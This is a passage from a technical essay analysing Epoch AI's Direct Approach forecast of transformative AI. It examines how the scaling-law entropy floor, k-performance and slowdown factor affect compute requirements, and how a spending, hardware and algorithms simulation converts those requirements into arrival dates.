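|---|---|---|---|
| 3,129 tokens | 10^34.4 | 10^29.7 | 10^24.9 |
| 21,000 tokens | 10^39.8 | 10^35.1 | 10^30.3 |
| 141,714 tokens | 10^45.2 | 10^40.5 | 10^35.7 |

The lowest figure, 10^24.9, was within reach of the largest training runs of early 2023, which had not transformed the economy. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore reduced the weight their distribution gave to values near and below 10^25.

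The compute estimate also depends on the confidence level. Epoch's explanation of the test uses 99% as its example, but its chart of k-performance against compute uses 90%. An ideal judge needs 2.6 times as many tokens to be 99% sure as to be 90% sure, so at 99% the same 21,000 tokens would allow a larger KL divergence and take about 460 times less compute.

The median of 21,000 tokens is also much longer than a typical paper. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which turns the method into a forecast with adjustable inputs, cites an average paper length of 8.4 pages, or about 5,600 tokens. With that length and a slowdown of 53, the requirement is about 10^31.3 operations, nearly four orders of magnitude lower.

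Two misprints matter little. Barnett and Besiroglu's paper omits the exponent in the formula for G, which makes G 1.20 instead of 1.34. This changes the required compute by less than 1%, because near the optimum the loss hardly depends on the exact split between parameters and training data. Epoch AI gives A as 306 instead of 406.4. Required compute is proportional to A^(1/α), so if the simulation used 306, its compute requirements were too low by a factor of about 2.3.

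Barnett's own estimate was a little lower than the worked example. Assuming 2022 algorithms, he put his central estimate between 10^30 and 10^35 operations and took about 10^40 as a reasonable hard upper bound. He based these figures on his judgment of how long a text Chinchilla could write before it lost coherence. The formula gives Chinchilla a KL divergence of about 0.25, so an ideal judge would need only seven tokens to tell its text from human writing. If Chinchilla could manage a tweet but not a short blog post, the slowdown is between 10 and 50. For a paper of 5,600 tokens, that gives 10^31.5 to 10^36 operations, slightly higher than Barnett's central range.

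This way of setting the slowdown replaces a guess about human judges with a guess about Chinchilla's writing, which anyone can check by reading some of it. But it still assumes the same slowdown applies to a model whose KL divergence is more than 50 times smaller than Chinchilla's.

### Why the result is an upper bound

Indistinguishability is sufficient for competence but not necessary. A program can play Go better than any human and still be easy to recognise, because it chooses moves no human would choose. A model could likewise do excellent research in a style that any judge would spot within a paragraph. A developer who needs only the competence may need much less compute than one who must also copy every human habit. Other training methods might also reach competence with less compute. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting*, a 2024 walkthrough of the method, adds that AI might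 transform society by some route other than automating science.

Epoch AI calls the result a soft upper bound and lowers it before making a forecast. It multiplies each requirement's distance from 10^25, measured in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths, which turns 10^35.1 into 10^32.2. The factor is a judgment about how loose the bound is, and no measurement supports it. In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett gave a personal distribution that assumed 2023 algorithms and was centred on about 10^32 operations, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

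Sempere described the result as a forecast of an upper bound that holds only if scaling laws continue as they have and the simplifications don't introduce too much error. If loss flattens earlier than the Chinchilla formula predicts, a developer could use 10^35 operations and still have a model that a judge recognises quickly.

### Why the floor cancels out

The KL divergence that the method needs is the loss minus the floor:

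L − E = (E + A / N^α + B / D^β) − E = A / N^α + B / D^β

The entropy floor *E* drops out, and the rest of the calculation uses only A, B, α and β, the k-performance, the slowdown and the confidence level. If the floor changes from 1.69 to 1.5 or 1.9 and the other four constants keep their published values, the worked example still gives 10^35 operations. The absolute loss target moves up or down with the floor, so the distance between them stays the same. Epoch AI's model therefore has inputs for A, B, α and β but none for *E*.

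Branwen's target was an absolute loss, but Barnett and Besiroglu's is a distance above the entropy floor, so a forecaster who accepts the scaling law's other four constants doesn't need to know the floor.

However, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated those four constants and the floor together from the same runs, so a different floor would require different values for the other four to fit the same data. Epoch AI's simulation draws β from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. Raising β by that amount, from 0.28 to 0.33, while holding A, B and α fixed lowers the requirement in the worked example from 10^35.1 to 10^32.2, but it also lowers the predicted reducible loss at Chinchilla's compute from 0.24 to 0.12 nats. Keeping the total loss there at 1.93 would then require raising the floor to about 1.81. Matching the loss at 10^21 operations as well would require changing A and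 B.

A simulation without *E* can't make these adjustments, so some of its draws describe loss curves that no one has observed. Algebraically, the floor has no separate effect on required compute, but it can still affect compute through the other constants. The size of that effect depends on how the loss data constrain all five constants together.

### Does the floor belong to language?

When Barnett presented the method in 2023, one commenter objected that the irreducible loss need not be related to the entropy of natural text, because it is specific to an architecture, a training method and a dataset. The commenter also asked why this loss should be informative about human-level reasoning, since people are probably worse at predicting tokens than any GPT model.

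On the second point, Barnett replied that his method depends on whether people can distinguish long outputs, not on how well they predict tokens, and that he expected the two approaches to give very different results. This is a good answer, and it means the method avoids the problem with the earlier human-level targets.

He agreed that the commenter was literally correct about the floor. But he argued that if a class of models is large enough, its floor should correspond to the entropy of language, because one can define entropy as the limit that such models approach as their capacity grows. He conceded that nobody can be sure the models in the Chinchilla study would converge on the entropy of English, and that there is reason to think they would not, because their context window is limited.

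The concession matters because the method treats reducible loss as KL divergence. Suppose again that the floor is 1.69 and the entropy is 1.60. However much compute a developer uses, the KL divergence never falls below 0.09, and an ideal judge never needs more than about 20 tokens. With a slowdown of 53, the model's k-performance can't exceed about 1,000 tokens, far short of 21,000. To reach 21,000 tokens, the floor has to be within 0.0044 nats of the entropy, but Hoffmann and colleagues give it only to the nearest 0.01.

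A limited context window could easily create a gap of that size. Developers could close it, on Barnett's argument, by building models with longer contexts. But those models might follow a scaling law with different constants, and the 10^35 figure was calculated with the old ones.

The commenter also did not see why loss on general internet text should carry over to scientific papers. The floor for scientific papers would cancel out just as the floor for web text does, but A, B, α and β would still have to be the values for scientific papers, and Barnett said he had no such data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated one of their methods on web pages and on computer code, and found that the best model size grew with compute to the power 0.50 and 0.53 respectively, close to their earlier result. This shows that their advice on splitting compute carries over, but not how fast the reducible loss falls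 on other kinds of text.

### A "dangling parameter"

Sempere also worried that the floor, *E*, can only be estimated together with the formula's other constants, and wrote that it "seems to take the role of a dangling parameter". With A, B, α and β and the choice of formula also adjustable, he thought there was a lot of freedom to fit past data.

*E* cancels out of the final formula, so an error in it can't enter the forecast directly. This only partly addresses his remark, which is about the fit. There, the choice of floor influences γ, the constant the forecast depends on most.

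Hoffmann and colleagues fitted five constants to more than 400 runs, so the formula can't fit all the noise in the data, but the forecast extends far beyond the range of compute they tested. The nine fixed levels of compute at which they compared model sizes ran from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations. At the top of that range the fitted reducible loss is about 0.54 nats. The worked example needs 0.0044, which is 120 times smaller and would take about 13.6 orders of magnitude more compute. Beyond that range they had only two comparable large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla. They also saw some curvature in the relation between compute and the best model size, so fits to the smallest models gave different projections from fits to the largest.

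Sempere had no strong opinion on whether the law overfitted past data. He expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether scaling laws would continue as they had, but thought a forecast that assumed they would was still worth having, and he recommended publication. A year later Besiroglu and colleagues published their corrected constants.

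## How much compute a tenth of a nat adds or removes

The entropy floor cancelled out of the Direct Approach because that calculation kept A, B, α and β at their published values while *E* changed. With those constants fixed, changing the floor shifts every model's predicted loss by the same amount. A floor of 1.89 instead of 1.69 would raise the predicted loss of a model with Chinchilla's compute from 1.93 to 2.13 nats. But a new estimate of the floor can't change a trained model's actual loss. A forecaster who revises the floor should therefore adjust the reducible part so that the curve still passes through the loss reached with some known amount of compute.

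### A curve through Chinchilla's loss

Chinchilla is the natural point to hold fixed. The published scaling law gives it a loss of 1.93 nats at its training compute of 5.9 × 10^23 operations, though a fitted value is slightly less reliable than a measured one. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives about 1.97 nats for the same model.

Call this compute C₁ and this loss L₁, and let L* be the loss target and C* the compute that reaches it. The scaling law holds at both points, so we can divide one equation by the other, and the fitted scale C₀ drops out:

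C* = C₁ · ((L₁ − E) / (L* − E))^(1/γ)

The numerator is the reducible loss at Chinchilla's compute, and the denominator is the reducible loss at the target. For now γ stays at 0.154, and 1/γ is 6.51 when computed from the unrounded γ. Moving the floor in this way is equivalent to multiplying A and B by the same factor. At a floor of 1.89, for example, both fall to a sixth of their published values. The best split between parameters and text doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratio of A to B.

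Each halving of the reducible loss takes 91 times the compute, or 1.96 orders of magnitude, so the forecast depends on how many halvings separate Chinchilla's loss from the target.

### A target at a fixed distance above the floor

The Direct Approach sets its target a small distance ε above the floor, so L* − E is always ε, and

C* = C₁ · ((L₁ − E) / ε)^(1/γ)

The median guesses of Epoch's staff gave an ε of 0.0044 nats. With that distance, the required compute is:

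| Entropy floor (nats per token) | Reducible loss at Chinchilla's compute | Halvings needed | Compute needed (operations) | Slope (orders of magnitude per nat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 | 0.44 | 6.6 | 10^36.8 | −6.4 |
| 1.59 | 0.34 | 6.3 | 10^36.1 | −8.3 |
| 1.69 | 0.24 | 5.8 | 10^35.1 | −11.8 |
| 1.79 | 0.14 | 5.0 | 10^33.6 | −20.2 |
| 1.89 | 0.04 | 3.2 | 10^30.0 | −70.7 |

A higher assumed entropy floor lowers the compute requirement. Compared with the published floor of 1.69 nats, a floor of 1.59 multiplies the requirement by about 10, and a floor of 1.79 divides it by about 33. Raising the floor from 1.79 to 1.89 divides it by another 3,500.

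The last column is the rate of change at each floor. Taking the logarithm of the formula and differentiating with respect to *E* gives

d(log₁₀ C*) / dE = −1 / (γ · ln 10 · (L₁ − E)) = −2.83 / (L₁ − E)

At a floor of 1.69, the slope is −11.8 orders of magnitude of compute per nat, so raising the floor by 0.01 cuts the compute by about a quarter. The slope is only reliable for small changes. For a tenth of a nat it gives 1.18 orders of magnitude in either direction, but in the table, lowering the floor by that much adds 1.5 and raising it removes 1.0.

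The slope does not depend on the distance ε. A forecaster who requires a k-performance of 3,000 tokens and one who requires 140,000 get compute estimates that differ by roughly eleven orders of magnitude, but a given change in the floor multiplies both estimates by the same factor.

The compute requirement depends on the difference between Chinchilla's loss of 1.93 and the floor, so the loss matters as much as the floor does. If the loss were 1.97 and the floor 1.69, the requirement would be 2.7 times as high. With a floor of 1.89, the same change in loss would make the requirement about 90 times as high, because it would double the reducible loss from 0.04 to 0.08.

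### An absolute loss target

Branwen's target of 0.86 nats was an absolute loss, but it is below every floor in the table. A target of 1.75 is easier to work with. Now L* stays put while the floor moves, and both parts of the fraction change:

| Entropy floor (nats per token) | Reducible loss at Chinchilla's compute | Reducible loss at the target | Halvings needed | Compute needed (operations) | Slope (orders of magnitude per nat) |
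|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.8 | 10^25.3 | +4.5 |
| 1.59 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 10^25.9 | +9.4 |
| 1.69 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 10^27.7 | +35 |
| 1.74 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 4.2 | 10^32.1 | +268 |
| 1.75 or more | 0.18 or less | none | no finite number | no finite amount | – |

Here a higher floor means more compute. Between 1.69 and 1.74, a difference of a twentieth of a nat, the requirement grows by a factor of about 25,000, and another hundredth puts the target out of reach. The slope is

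d(log₁₀ C*) / dE = 2.83 · (1 / (L* − E) − 1 / (L₁ − E))

This is positive for any target below Chinchilla's loss, because L* − E is then the smaller of the two distances.

An absolute loss target also implies a different quality of writing at each floor. If a judge is 53 times slower than ideal (the median guess for the slowdown factor) and reducible loss is treated as KL divergence, a model with a loss of 1.75 has a k-performance of about 360 tokens at a floor of 1.49. That rises to about 1,550 tokens at a floor of 1.69 and about 9,300 at 1.74. So part of the extra compute in the lower rows goes toward a better model. A forecaster who fixes an absolute loss and then raises the floor makes the standard stricter, perhaps without meaning to.

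### Why the signs differ

The forecast depends on how many times the reducible loss must halve to get from its starting value to the target. Raising the entropy floor lowers the reducible loss at the start and at the target by the same number of nats, unless one of those values is held fixed.

When the target is set 0.0044 above the floor, a higher floor raises the target by the same amount. Chinchilla's loss stays the same, so it is closer to the floor, and fewer halvings of that gap are needed to reach the target.

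With an absolute loss target, raising the floor lowers the reducible loss both at Chinchilla's compute and at the target, but the proportional drop is larger at the target because the reducible loss there was smaller to begin with. Raising the floor from 1.59 to 1.69 lowers the reducible loss at Chinchilla's compute from 0.34 to 0.24, which by itself would cut the required compute by 1.0 order of magnitude. It also lowers the reducible loss at the target from 0.16 to 0.06, which raises the required compute by 2.8 orders of magnitude. The net effect is an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude.

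The two slopes have the same size and opposite signs when the target is halfway between the floor and Chinchilla's loss. For a floor of 1.69, the halfway point is 1.81. Lower absolute targets are more sensitive to the floor than the Direct Approach is. For a target of 1.75, the slope is three times as steep as the Direct Approach's.

Both curves are also lopsided, because the compute needed depends on the proportional change in reducible loss. If the target stays a fixed distance above the floor, subtracting 0.1 from a reducible loss of 0.24 leaves 58% of it and lowers the number of halvings needed by 0.78, while adding 0.1 raises it by only 0.50. As the floor approaches Chinchilla's loss of 1.93, each further hundredth removes a larger share of the remaining reducible loss. With a floor of 1.9256, Chinchilla would be 0.0044 above it and would already meet the target.

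With the absolute target, the large errors come from setting the floor too high. A floor that is too high by 0.06 nats makes the required compute infinite. A floor that is too low causes only a small error, because even a floor of zero leaves about a seventh of a halving to go, and the required compute can never fall below Chinchilla's. With both targets, raising the floor changes the forecast more than lowering it does, but it sharply increases the required compute with the absolute target and sharply reduces it with the other.

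### Why the floor moved

Real targets need not fit either description exactly. Suppose that when the floor rises, the target rises by a fraction φ of the same amount. The slope becomes

2.83 · ((1 − φ) / (L* − E) − 1 / (L₁ − E))

This formula reduces to the one for a fixed distance when φ is 1 and to the one for an absolute target when φ is 0. A higher floor means more compute when φ is below the value at which 1 − φ equals the ratio of the two reducible losses, and less compute when φ is above it. That value is 75% for the target of 1.75 with a floor of 1.69, and 98% for a target only 0.0044 above the floor.

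A fitted floor can go up for more than one reason. If a new study raises it from 1.69 to 1.70, one explanation is that text is less predictable than people believed. In that case the perfect predictor's loss is higher too, so the Direct Approach's target moves from 1.6944 to 1.7044 and the compute required falls by about a quarter.

The other explanation is that the text's entropy is unchanged, but this type of model can't learn the last hundredth of a nat. The target then remains 1.6944, which is below the floor, so no amount of compute reaches it. Even a rise of 0.001 nats would multiply the required compute by about five if it came from the model rather than the text.

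The loss curve looks the same under either explanation. Choosing between them requires an independent estimate of the text's entropy, and the published estimates for English are much too coarse to resolve a difference of a hundredth of a nat. The sign in the first table therefore depends on the assumption that the fitted floor is the entropy of the text, which the curve can't confirm.

### Compared with k-performance and the slowdown factor

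The floor is only one of the uncertain inputs to the Direct Approach. If *k* is the required k-performance and *s* is the slowdown factor, the target distance at 90% confidence is 1.758 · s / k, and the formula becomes

C* = C₁ · ((L₁ − E) · k / (1.758 · s))^(1/γ)

The reducible loss at Chinchilla's compute, the k-performance and the slowdown factor all enter through the same power, so we can compare them directly. The table starts from a floor of 1.69 and the median guesses for the other two:

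| Change | Effect on required compute (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| k-performance ten times higher | +6.5 |
| Slowdown factor ten times higher | −6.5 |
| k-performance from the 15th to the 85th percentile of the staff's guesses | +10.8 |
| Slowdown factor from the 15th to the 85th percentile | −9.6 |
| Floor from 1.69 to 1.59 | +1.0 |
| Floor from 1.69 to 1.79 | −1.5 |
| Floor from 1.69 to 1.89 | −5.1 |
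| Floor from 1.69 to 0 | +5.9 |

Raising the entropy floor by a tenth of a nat has the same effect as lowering the required k-performance from 21,000 tokens to about 12,000, and lowering the floor by a tenth is like raising the requirement to about 30,000. No one can currently show that 21,000 is a better choice than 12,000 or 30,000, so for floors between about 1.6 and 1.8 nats, the exact floor matters less than the k-performance requirement.

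Lowering the floor cannot add as much compute as a tenfold increase in k-performance does. Even setting the floor to zero, which would be absurd with this exponent, adds less than 6.5 orders of magnitude. Raising the floor can match the effect of a tenfold change in k-performance, but the floor would have to reach about 1.906, within 0.03 nats of Chinchilla's loss.

Barnett and Besiroglu suspected that the k-performance requirement might be a larger source of uncertainty than the constants of the scaling law. The table supports this as far as the floor is concerned. They also thought that experiments could cut the uncertainty by several orders of magnitude. They suggested measuring the slowdown factor with human judges, and applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go to compare its predictions with the compute that programs needed to master those games. If experiments like these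 narrowed both guesses to within a factor of 1.5, each would contribute about 1.1 orders of magnitude in either direction, no more than a tenth of a nat in the floor does.

### A slowdown factor taken from Chinchilla's writing

The comparison so far treats the floor and the slowdown factor as independent. They are independent when the slowdown is a guess about human judges, but not in Barnett's personal estimate, where he estimated the slowdown from Chinchilla's output.

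Suppose a judge decides that Chinchilla's text holds up for *m* tokens. The slowdown factor that makes this true is m · (L₁ − E) / 1.758, which depends on the floor. If we put it into the formula above, the reducible loss at Chinchilla's compute cancels, and what remains is

C* = C₁ · (k / m)^(1/γ)

The floor cancels out again, this time without requiring Chinchilla's loss to change. Suppose *m* is 388 tokens, which is what a slowdown of 53 implies at a floor of 1.69. If the floor is really 1.89, Chinchilla was much closer to perfect prediction, so the judge who still caught it after 388 tokens must be sharper, with a slowdown of about 9. A sharper judge requires a smaller distance above the floor, and the two corrections offset each other exactly, so the requirement remains 10^35.1 operations at every floor in the first table.

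This version is more robust than the original in one respect, because it compares one length of text with another and doesn't require an estimate of how unpredictable text is. But the result now depends heavily on *m*. Doubling *m* divides the compute by 91, and two readers of the same Chinchilla samples could easily arrive at values that differ by a factor of two.

The same tenth-of-a-nat change in the assumed entropy floor can therefore increase the compute estimate, decrease it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the forecaster holds fixed. Each of these choices is defensible, but all of them also hold γ fixed.

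### When the exponent moves with the floor

A real refit has to match both the loss at one point and how fast the loss fell across many training runs. That rate is γ times the reducible loss. A higher floor makes the reducible loss smaller at every point, so γ has to go up to produce the same fall.

We can work out roughly how much. At 10^20 operations, near the middle of the range of the smaller runs, the published law gives a loss of 2.60 nats, of which 0.91 is reducible, so γ times the reducible loss is 0.140. If we keep both the loss and its rate of fall at that point, then

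γ = 0.140 / (2.60 − E)

A floor of 1.59 goes with a γ of 0.138, and a floor of 1.79 with 0.173. This rule agrees well with the refits that Besiroglu and colleagues ran on the reconstructed data. Their main fit has a floor of 1.82 and exponents that imply a γ of 0.178, where the rule gives 0.179. A second fit, which includes five outlying runs that the main fit excludes, has a floor of 1.89 and a γ of 0.196, where the rule gives 0.197. Both refits use nearly the same data, so the agreement probably overstates the rule's accuracy, but it suggests that the floor and the exponent move together in about this proportion.

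With the adjusted exponents, and the target again 0.0044 above the floor, the required compute is 10^39.1 for a floor of 1.49, 10^37.1 for 1.59, 10^35.1 for 1.69, 10^33.1 for 1.79 and 10^31.2 for 1.89. As before, a higher floor reduces the required compute, but each tenth of a nat now changes it by about two orders of magnitude wherever the floor starts. Holding γ fixed understated by half the effect of lowering the floor, and overstated the drop between 1.79 and 1.89. Most of the lopsidedness in the first table came from holding γ fixed and making every curve pass through Chinchilla's loss.

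The adjustment barely changes the compute needed to reach the absolute target. For floors of 1.49, 1.59, 1.69 and 1.74, the target of 1.75 requires 10^25.0, 10^25.8, 10^27.7 and 10^31.9 operations, all within 0.3 orders of magnitude of the earlier table. This target is much closer to the data, so the exponent has less effect and the result depends mostly on the gap between the target and the floor.

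Once the curves are matched at 10^20 operations, they no longer predict the same loss for Chinchilla. The prediction is about 1.89 with a floor of 1.59 and about 1.97 with a floor of 1.79. Measuring Chinchilla's loss on the same mixture of text as the smaller runs would therefore help to choose between the floors. But the measurement would have to be accurate to a hundredth or two, and Chinchilla's training differed from that of the smaller runs in ways that could shift its loss by that much. For instance, Hoffmann and colleagues changed the mixture slightly to supply enough tokens.

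The rule for γ gives only one curve for each floor, but the data allow a range of curves. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and fitted the same five-constant formula to each in the standard way. They then searched for other values of the constants that matched the runs at least as well, choosing those whose predictions differed most at 300 times the largest run's compute. Within each set, the fits' estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

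Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation, which better software could remove. The standard procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the best possible, and a looser fit allows more alternatives. But on artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that still differed by a factor of 75, although their errors were within 0.12% of each other and about 1% of the best possible. They had designed that example to be ambiguous, so it shows only that good optimisation doesn't guarantee a unique answer. In a separate artificial example, they mapped all the combinations of floor, coefficient and exponent that fitted acceptably. These formed a long, curved region in which changes in one constant offset changes in the others.

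Multiplying the largest compute among the Chinchilla runs by 300 gives 9 × 10^23 operations, only slightly more than Chinchilla itself used. The Direct Approach's median requirement is eleven orders of magnitude larger.

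## 2023–2024: turning compute requirements into arrival dates

A compute requirement becomes a date only once someone forecasts how much compute developers will have. Epoch AI did this for the Direct Approach in May 2023, with a web page on which readers could change the inputs and see the forecast move. Behind it is a simulation that runs the future many times with different random inputs. In each run, three quantities grow year by year: the dollars I that a developer would spend on one training run, the operations F that a dollar buys, and the gain M from better algorithms since 2022. Their product is effective compute, and transformative AI counts as achieved in year t if

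M_t · I_t · F_t > T

where T is the requirement from the Direct Approach. The probability for a given year is the share of runs that pass the test by then.

### Spending, algorithms and hardware

Spending starts at about $60 million and would grow by r_S percent a year if nothing held it back. Gross world product, P, starts at $117 trillion in 2023 and grows by r_P percent a year, and a single training run can absorb at most p percent of it. The yearly updates are

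S_(t+1) = (1 + r_S/100) · S_t

P_(t+1) = (1 + r_P/100) · P_t

I_(t+1) = κ(S_t, p · P_t / 100)

κ(v, l) = l · (1 − exp(−v/l))

S is what spending would be without a limit, and κ bends it smoothly towards the limit l. For an input v, κ returns 95% of v when v is a tenth of l, 63% of l when v equals l, and 95% of l when v is three times l. If x is v/l, spending grows at x/(eˣ − 1) of its unlimited rate, which is 95% at x = 0.1, 58% at x = 1 and 16% at x = 3. If unlimited spending triples every year, x goes from 0.1 to 3 in about three years, so the slowdown is quite abrupt.

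The central value of p is 0.14%, which in 2023 was about $165 billion for one training run. The 80% interval is 0.0137% to 1.46%, or roughly $16 billion to $1.7 trillion.

Algorithmic progress follows the same pattern:

M_t = κ(10^((t − 2022) · r), 10^a)

The rate r, in orders of magnitude a year, is the historical rate for image-recognition models multiplied by a factor for how well that rate transfers to potentially transformative models. Epoch AI puts the historical rate at 0.4, and the median for the factor in an internal poll was about 0.66, so r is about 0.27. The limit a has a median of 5.2 orders of magnitude.

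The simulation starts with a projection of top chip speeds and adds a gain from specialising chips for AI. The median gain is 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, until this extra gain reaches 250-fold. The simulation assumes that a chip costs $5,000 and lasts 1.2/(g + 0.1) years, where g is the yearly growth in chip speed. At 30% growth, owners replace a chip after three years, and if progress stopped they would keep it for twelve. Speed times lifetime, divided by price, gives the operations per dollar, about 4 × 10^17 in 2023. At that rate, $60 million buys 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

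Two of the printed equations would give wrong results if used to rebuild the simulation. The cap on specialisation is written as a maximum instead of a minimum, which would give every run the full 250-fold gain at once. The lifetime formula in the appendix uses the ratio of one year's speed to the previous year's instead of the growth rate used in the explanation, which would turn three years into about ten months.

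### What two orders of magnitude cost in years

Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale, and a change in the requirement converts simply:

years = orders of magnitude ÷ yearly growth in orders of magnitude

Changing the entropy floor by a tenth of a nat shifts the Direct Approach's compute requirement by roughly two orders of magnitude once the exponent adjusts. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5× a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, from higher spending and better hardware combined. The simulation's central rate for better algorithms adds another 0.27. At the combined rate of 0.97 orders of magnitude a year, growth covers the shift in 2.1 years.

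That pace depends on spending growth that can't last. Once spending reaches its cap it grows only with the world economy, at 1.9% a year or 0.008 orders of magnitude. If we take 30% a year for chip speed, which is Epoch AI's own example of quick improvement, and add the gains from specialisation, hardware contributes about 0.21. The rest has to come from algorithms, until they reach their limit too:

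| Situation | Growth from spending and hardware | Growth from algorithms | Years for two orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trends continue | 0.70 | 0.27 | 2.1 |
| Spending at its cap | 0.22 | 0.27 | 4.1 |
| Spending and algorithms at their limits | 0.22 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Chip specialisation used up as well | 0.12 | 0 | 16 |

The spending cap alone increases the shift in the arrival date from about two years to about four. The shift reaches a decade only if algorithmic progress has also run out. The same error in the entropy floor is a much bigger problem for a forecast of 2050 than for one of 2030.

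According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Four quarters at that level of spending would come to about a quarter of the central cap, though any single training run is only part of the total. The simulation leaves out another limit, the supply of chips. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, half the rate of the largest training runs, so those runs are taking a growing share of the new supply. If their growth also fell to 2.5×, the two orders of magnitude would take three years.

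We can see the stages in sequence by running the equations once, with every input at a central value. Spending starts at $60 million in 2023 and grows 196% a year, the middle of the range on the current version of the page, and the other inputs are those given above:

| Effective compute required (operations) | Date reached | Years since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 2028 | – |
| 10^32 | 2030 | 2 |
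| 10^34 | 2033 | 3 |
| 10^36 | 2037 | 4 |
| 10^38 | 2042 | 5 |
| 10^40 | 2053 | 11 |

In this run, spending reaches its cap around 2030 and algorithms reach their limit in the early 2040s. The Direct Approach's compute requirement of 10^35.1, from its worked example, is met in 2035. Adding two orders of magnitude moves that date to about 2039, and removing two moves it to 2031, so a change of a tenth of a nat shifts the date by about four years. But the simulation doesn't use 10^35.1 unmodified, and it has no setting for the entropy floor.

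### Scaling laws that no model obeys

Epoch AI left the floor out of the simulation because it cancels out of the Direct Approach. Each run draws the other four constants from independent normal distributions centred on the published scaling law, with standard deviations of 25 for A and B and 0.05 for α and β. Because the draws are independent, a run with an unusually low β is no more likely than any other to get a B that compensates for it.

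The constants multiply and divide one another, so changing one without adjusting the others can shift the predicted loss substantially. For Chinchilla, the data term, B / D^β, is 0.16 nats with the published constants. Lowering β by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.23, raises the term to 0.66. With the other constants at their published values, the formula then predicts a loss of about 2.43 nats for a model whose fitted loss is 1.93. About one draw in six has a β at least this low.

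At Chinchilla's scale, a floor of about 1.19 would give such a draw the right total loss. But for a small run on 10 billion tokens, the data term rises from 0.65 to 2.06 nats, so even with the lower floor the predicted loss is about 0.9 nats too high. The natural fix is a smaller B, but it would have to fall from 411 to about 100, which is twelve standard deviations, so in practice the simulation never draws a value that low.

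The β of 0.23 raises the worked requirement from 10^35.1 to 10^39.1 operations. A floor of 1.49 with its matching exponent happens to give the same requirement, but that curve agrees with the losses of the smaller runs in the middle of their range, while the curve with a β of 0.23 contradicts them. A better simulation would sample all five constants jointly, using their correlations in the fit, so that the floor's uncertainty would enter the forecast through the exponents.

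The effect on the overall forecast is smaller than this example suggests, because the guesses about k-performance and the slowdown factor are so wide. Together, they give the requirement a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude. Adding the draws of α and β raises that to about eight. The draws of A and B add very little, since moving either by one standard deviation changes the requirement by about a fifth.

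Epoch AI's page gives A as 306 instead of the published 406.4, which is probably a misprint. Researchers at Convergence Analysis copied the Python notebook that accompanies the Direct Approach, and they list 406 with the same standard deviation of 25. This isn't proof, because they also found that the notebook's results don't fully match the interactive page. Even if the simulation did use 306, the error would move the date by less than five months at today's pace.

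### Two adjustments that shrink the shift

Epoch AI changes its distribution over the compute requirement twice before comparing it with the compute available. Both changes reduce the effect of any revision to the scaling law, including one caused by the entropy floor.

One is an update on the fact that transformative AI had not arrived by 2023, when the largest training runs used about 10^25 operations. The update treats arrival as a random event that becomes more frequent as training runs grow. As the description reads, the chance per year of arrival with runs of size C is roughly (C/T)^0.3, and the evidence is eight years of runs at 10^17 operations, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25, all without transformative AI. The weight that a requirement keeps is the probability of seeing nothing over those eleven years:

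weight = exp(−[8 · (10^17/T)^0.3 + 2 · (10^23/T)^0.3 + (10^25/T)^0.3])

A requirement of 10^23 keeps 0.2% of its weight, 10^25 keeps 22%, 10^27 keeps 68%, and 10^30 keeps 95%. The change is gradual because the exponent is only 0.3. With an exponent of 1, requirements a little above 10^25 would have kept almost all their weight.

The other adjustment allows for the upper bound by multiplying the shift by five sevenths, so a shift of 2 in either direction becomes 1.43.

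To see the combined effect of the update and the rescaling, suppose the requirement is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10^35.1 with a standard deviation of eight orders of magnitude. The update removes most of the probability near and below 10^25, which raises the median to about 10^36.6, and the rescaling lowers it to about 10^33.3. If the floor moves so that every requirement falls by two orders of magnitude, more of the distribution lands in the region that the update discounts, so the median falls by only about 1.3 orders of magnitude before the rescaling and 0.9 after it. If every requirement rises by two, the median rises by about 1.5 before the rescaling and 1.1 after it. A tenth of a nat therefore shifts the median by about one order of magnitude in the simulation, compared with two in the scaling law. In the central run above, that moves the date by about a year and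 a half in one direction and two years in the other, compared with four years for the unadjusted requirement.

The discount for 10^25 is reasonable, within limits, because a compute requirement that developers have already met without producing the predicted AI is probably wrong. A forecaster who thought the upper bound was tight would drop the rescaling, which would restore more of the entropy floor's effect on the forecast.

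### Three medians from one scaling law

Epoch AI's median forecast moved seven years earlier with no change to the scaling law. Rose Hadshar, in a 2023 comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute, reported a median of 2036 under the default inputs at the time. Convergence Analysis gave the median as 2033 in May 2024. Epoch's page now shows 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050.

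The page's change log lists several possible explanations for the difference between 2033 and 2029. In July 2023 Epoch AI replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress (0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year) with an estimate from computer vision, and revised the adjustment for the upper bound. In August it fixed a bug that had produced extremely low compute requirements in a few simulations. In October it raised its estimate of spending growth from 34–91% a year to 146–246%, by following all significant training runs instead of only the very largest, and slightly raised its estimate of algorithmic progress. In January 2024 it stopped forcing all the probability to fall before 2100. The log doesn't give the median after each change, and its last entry predates the article by Convergence Analysis, so it is unclear whether 2033 or 2029 came first. The appendix still lists the spending growth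 estimate from before October 2023.

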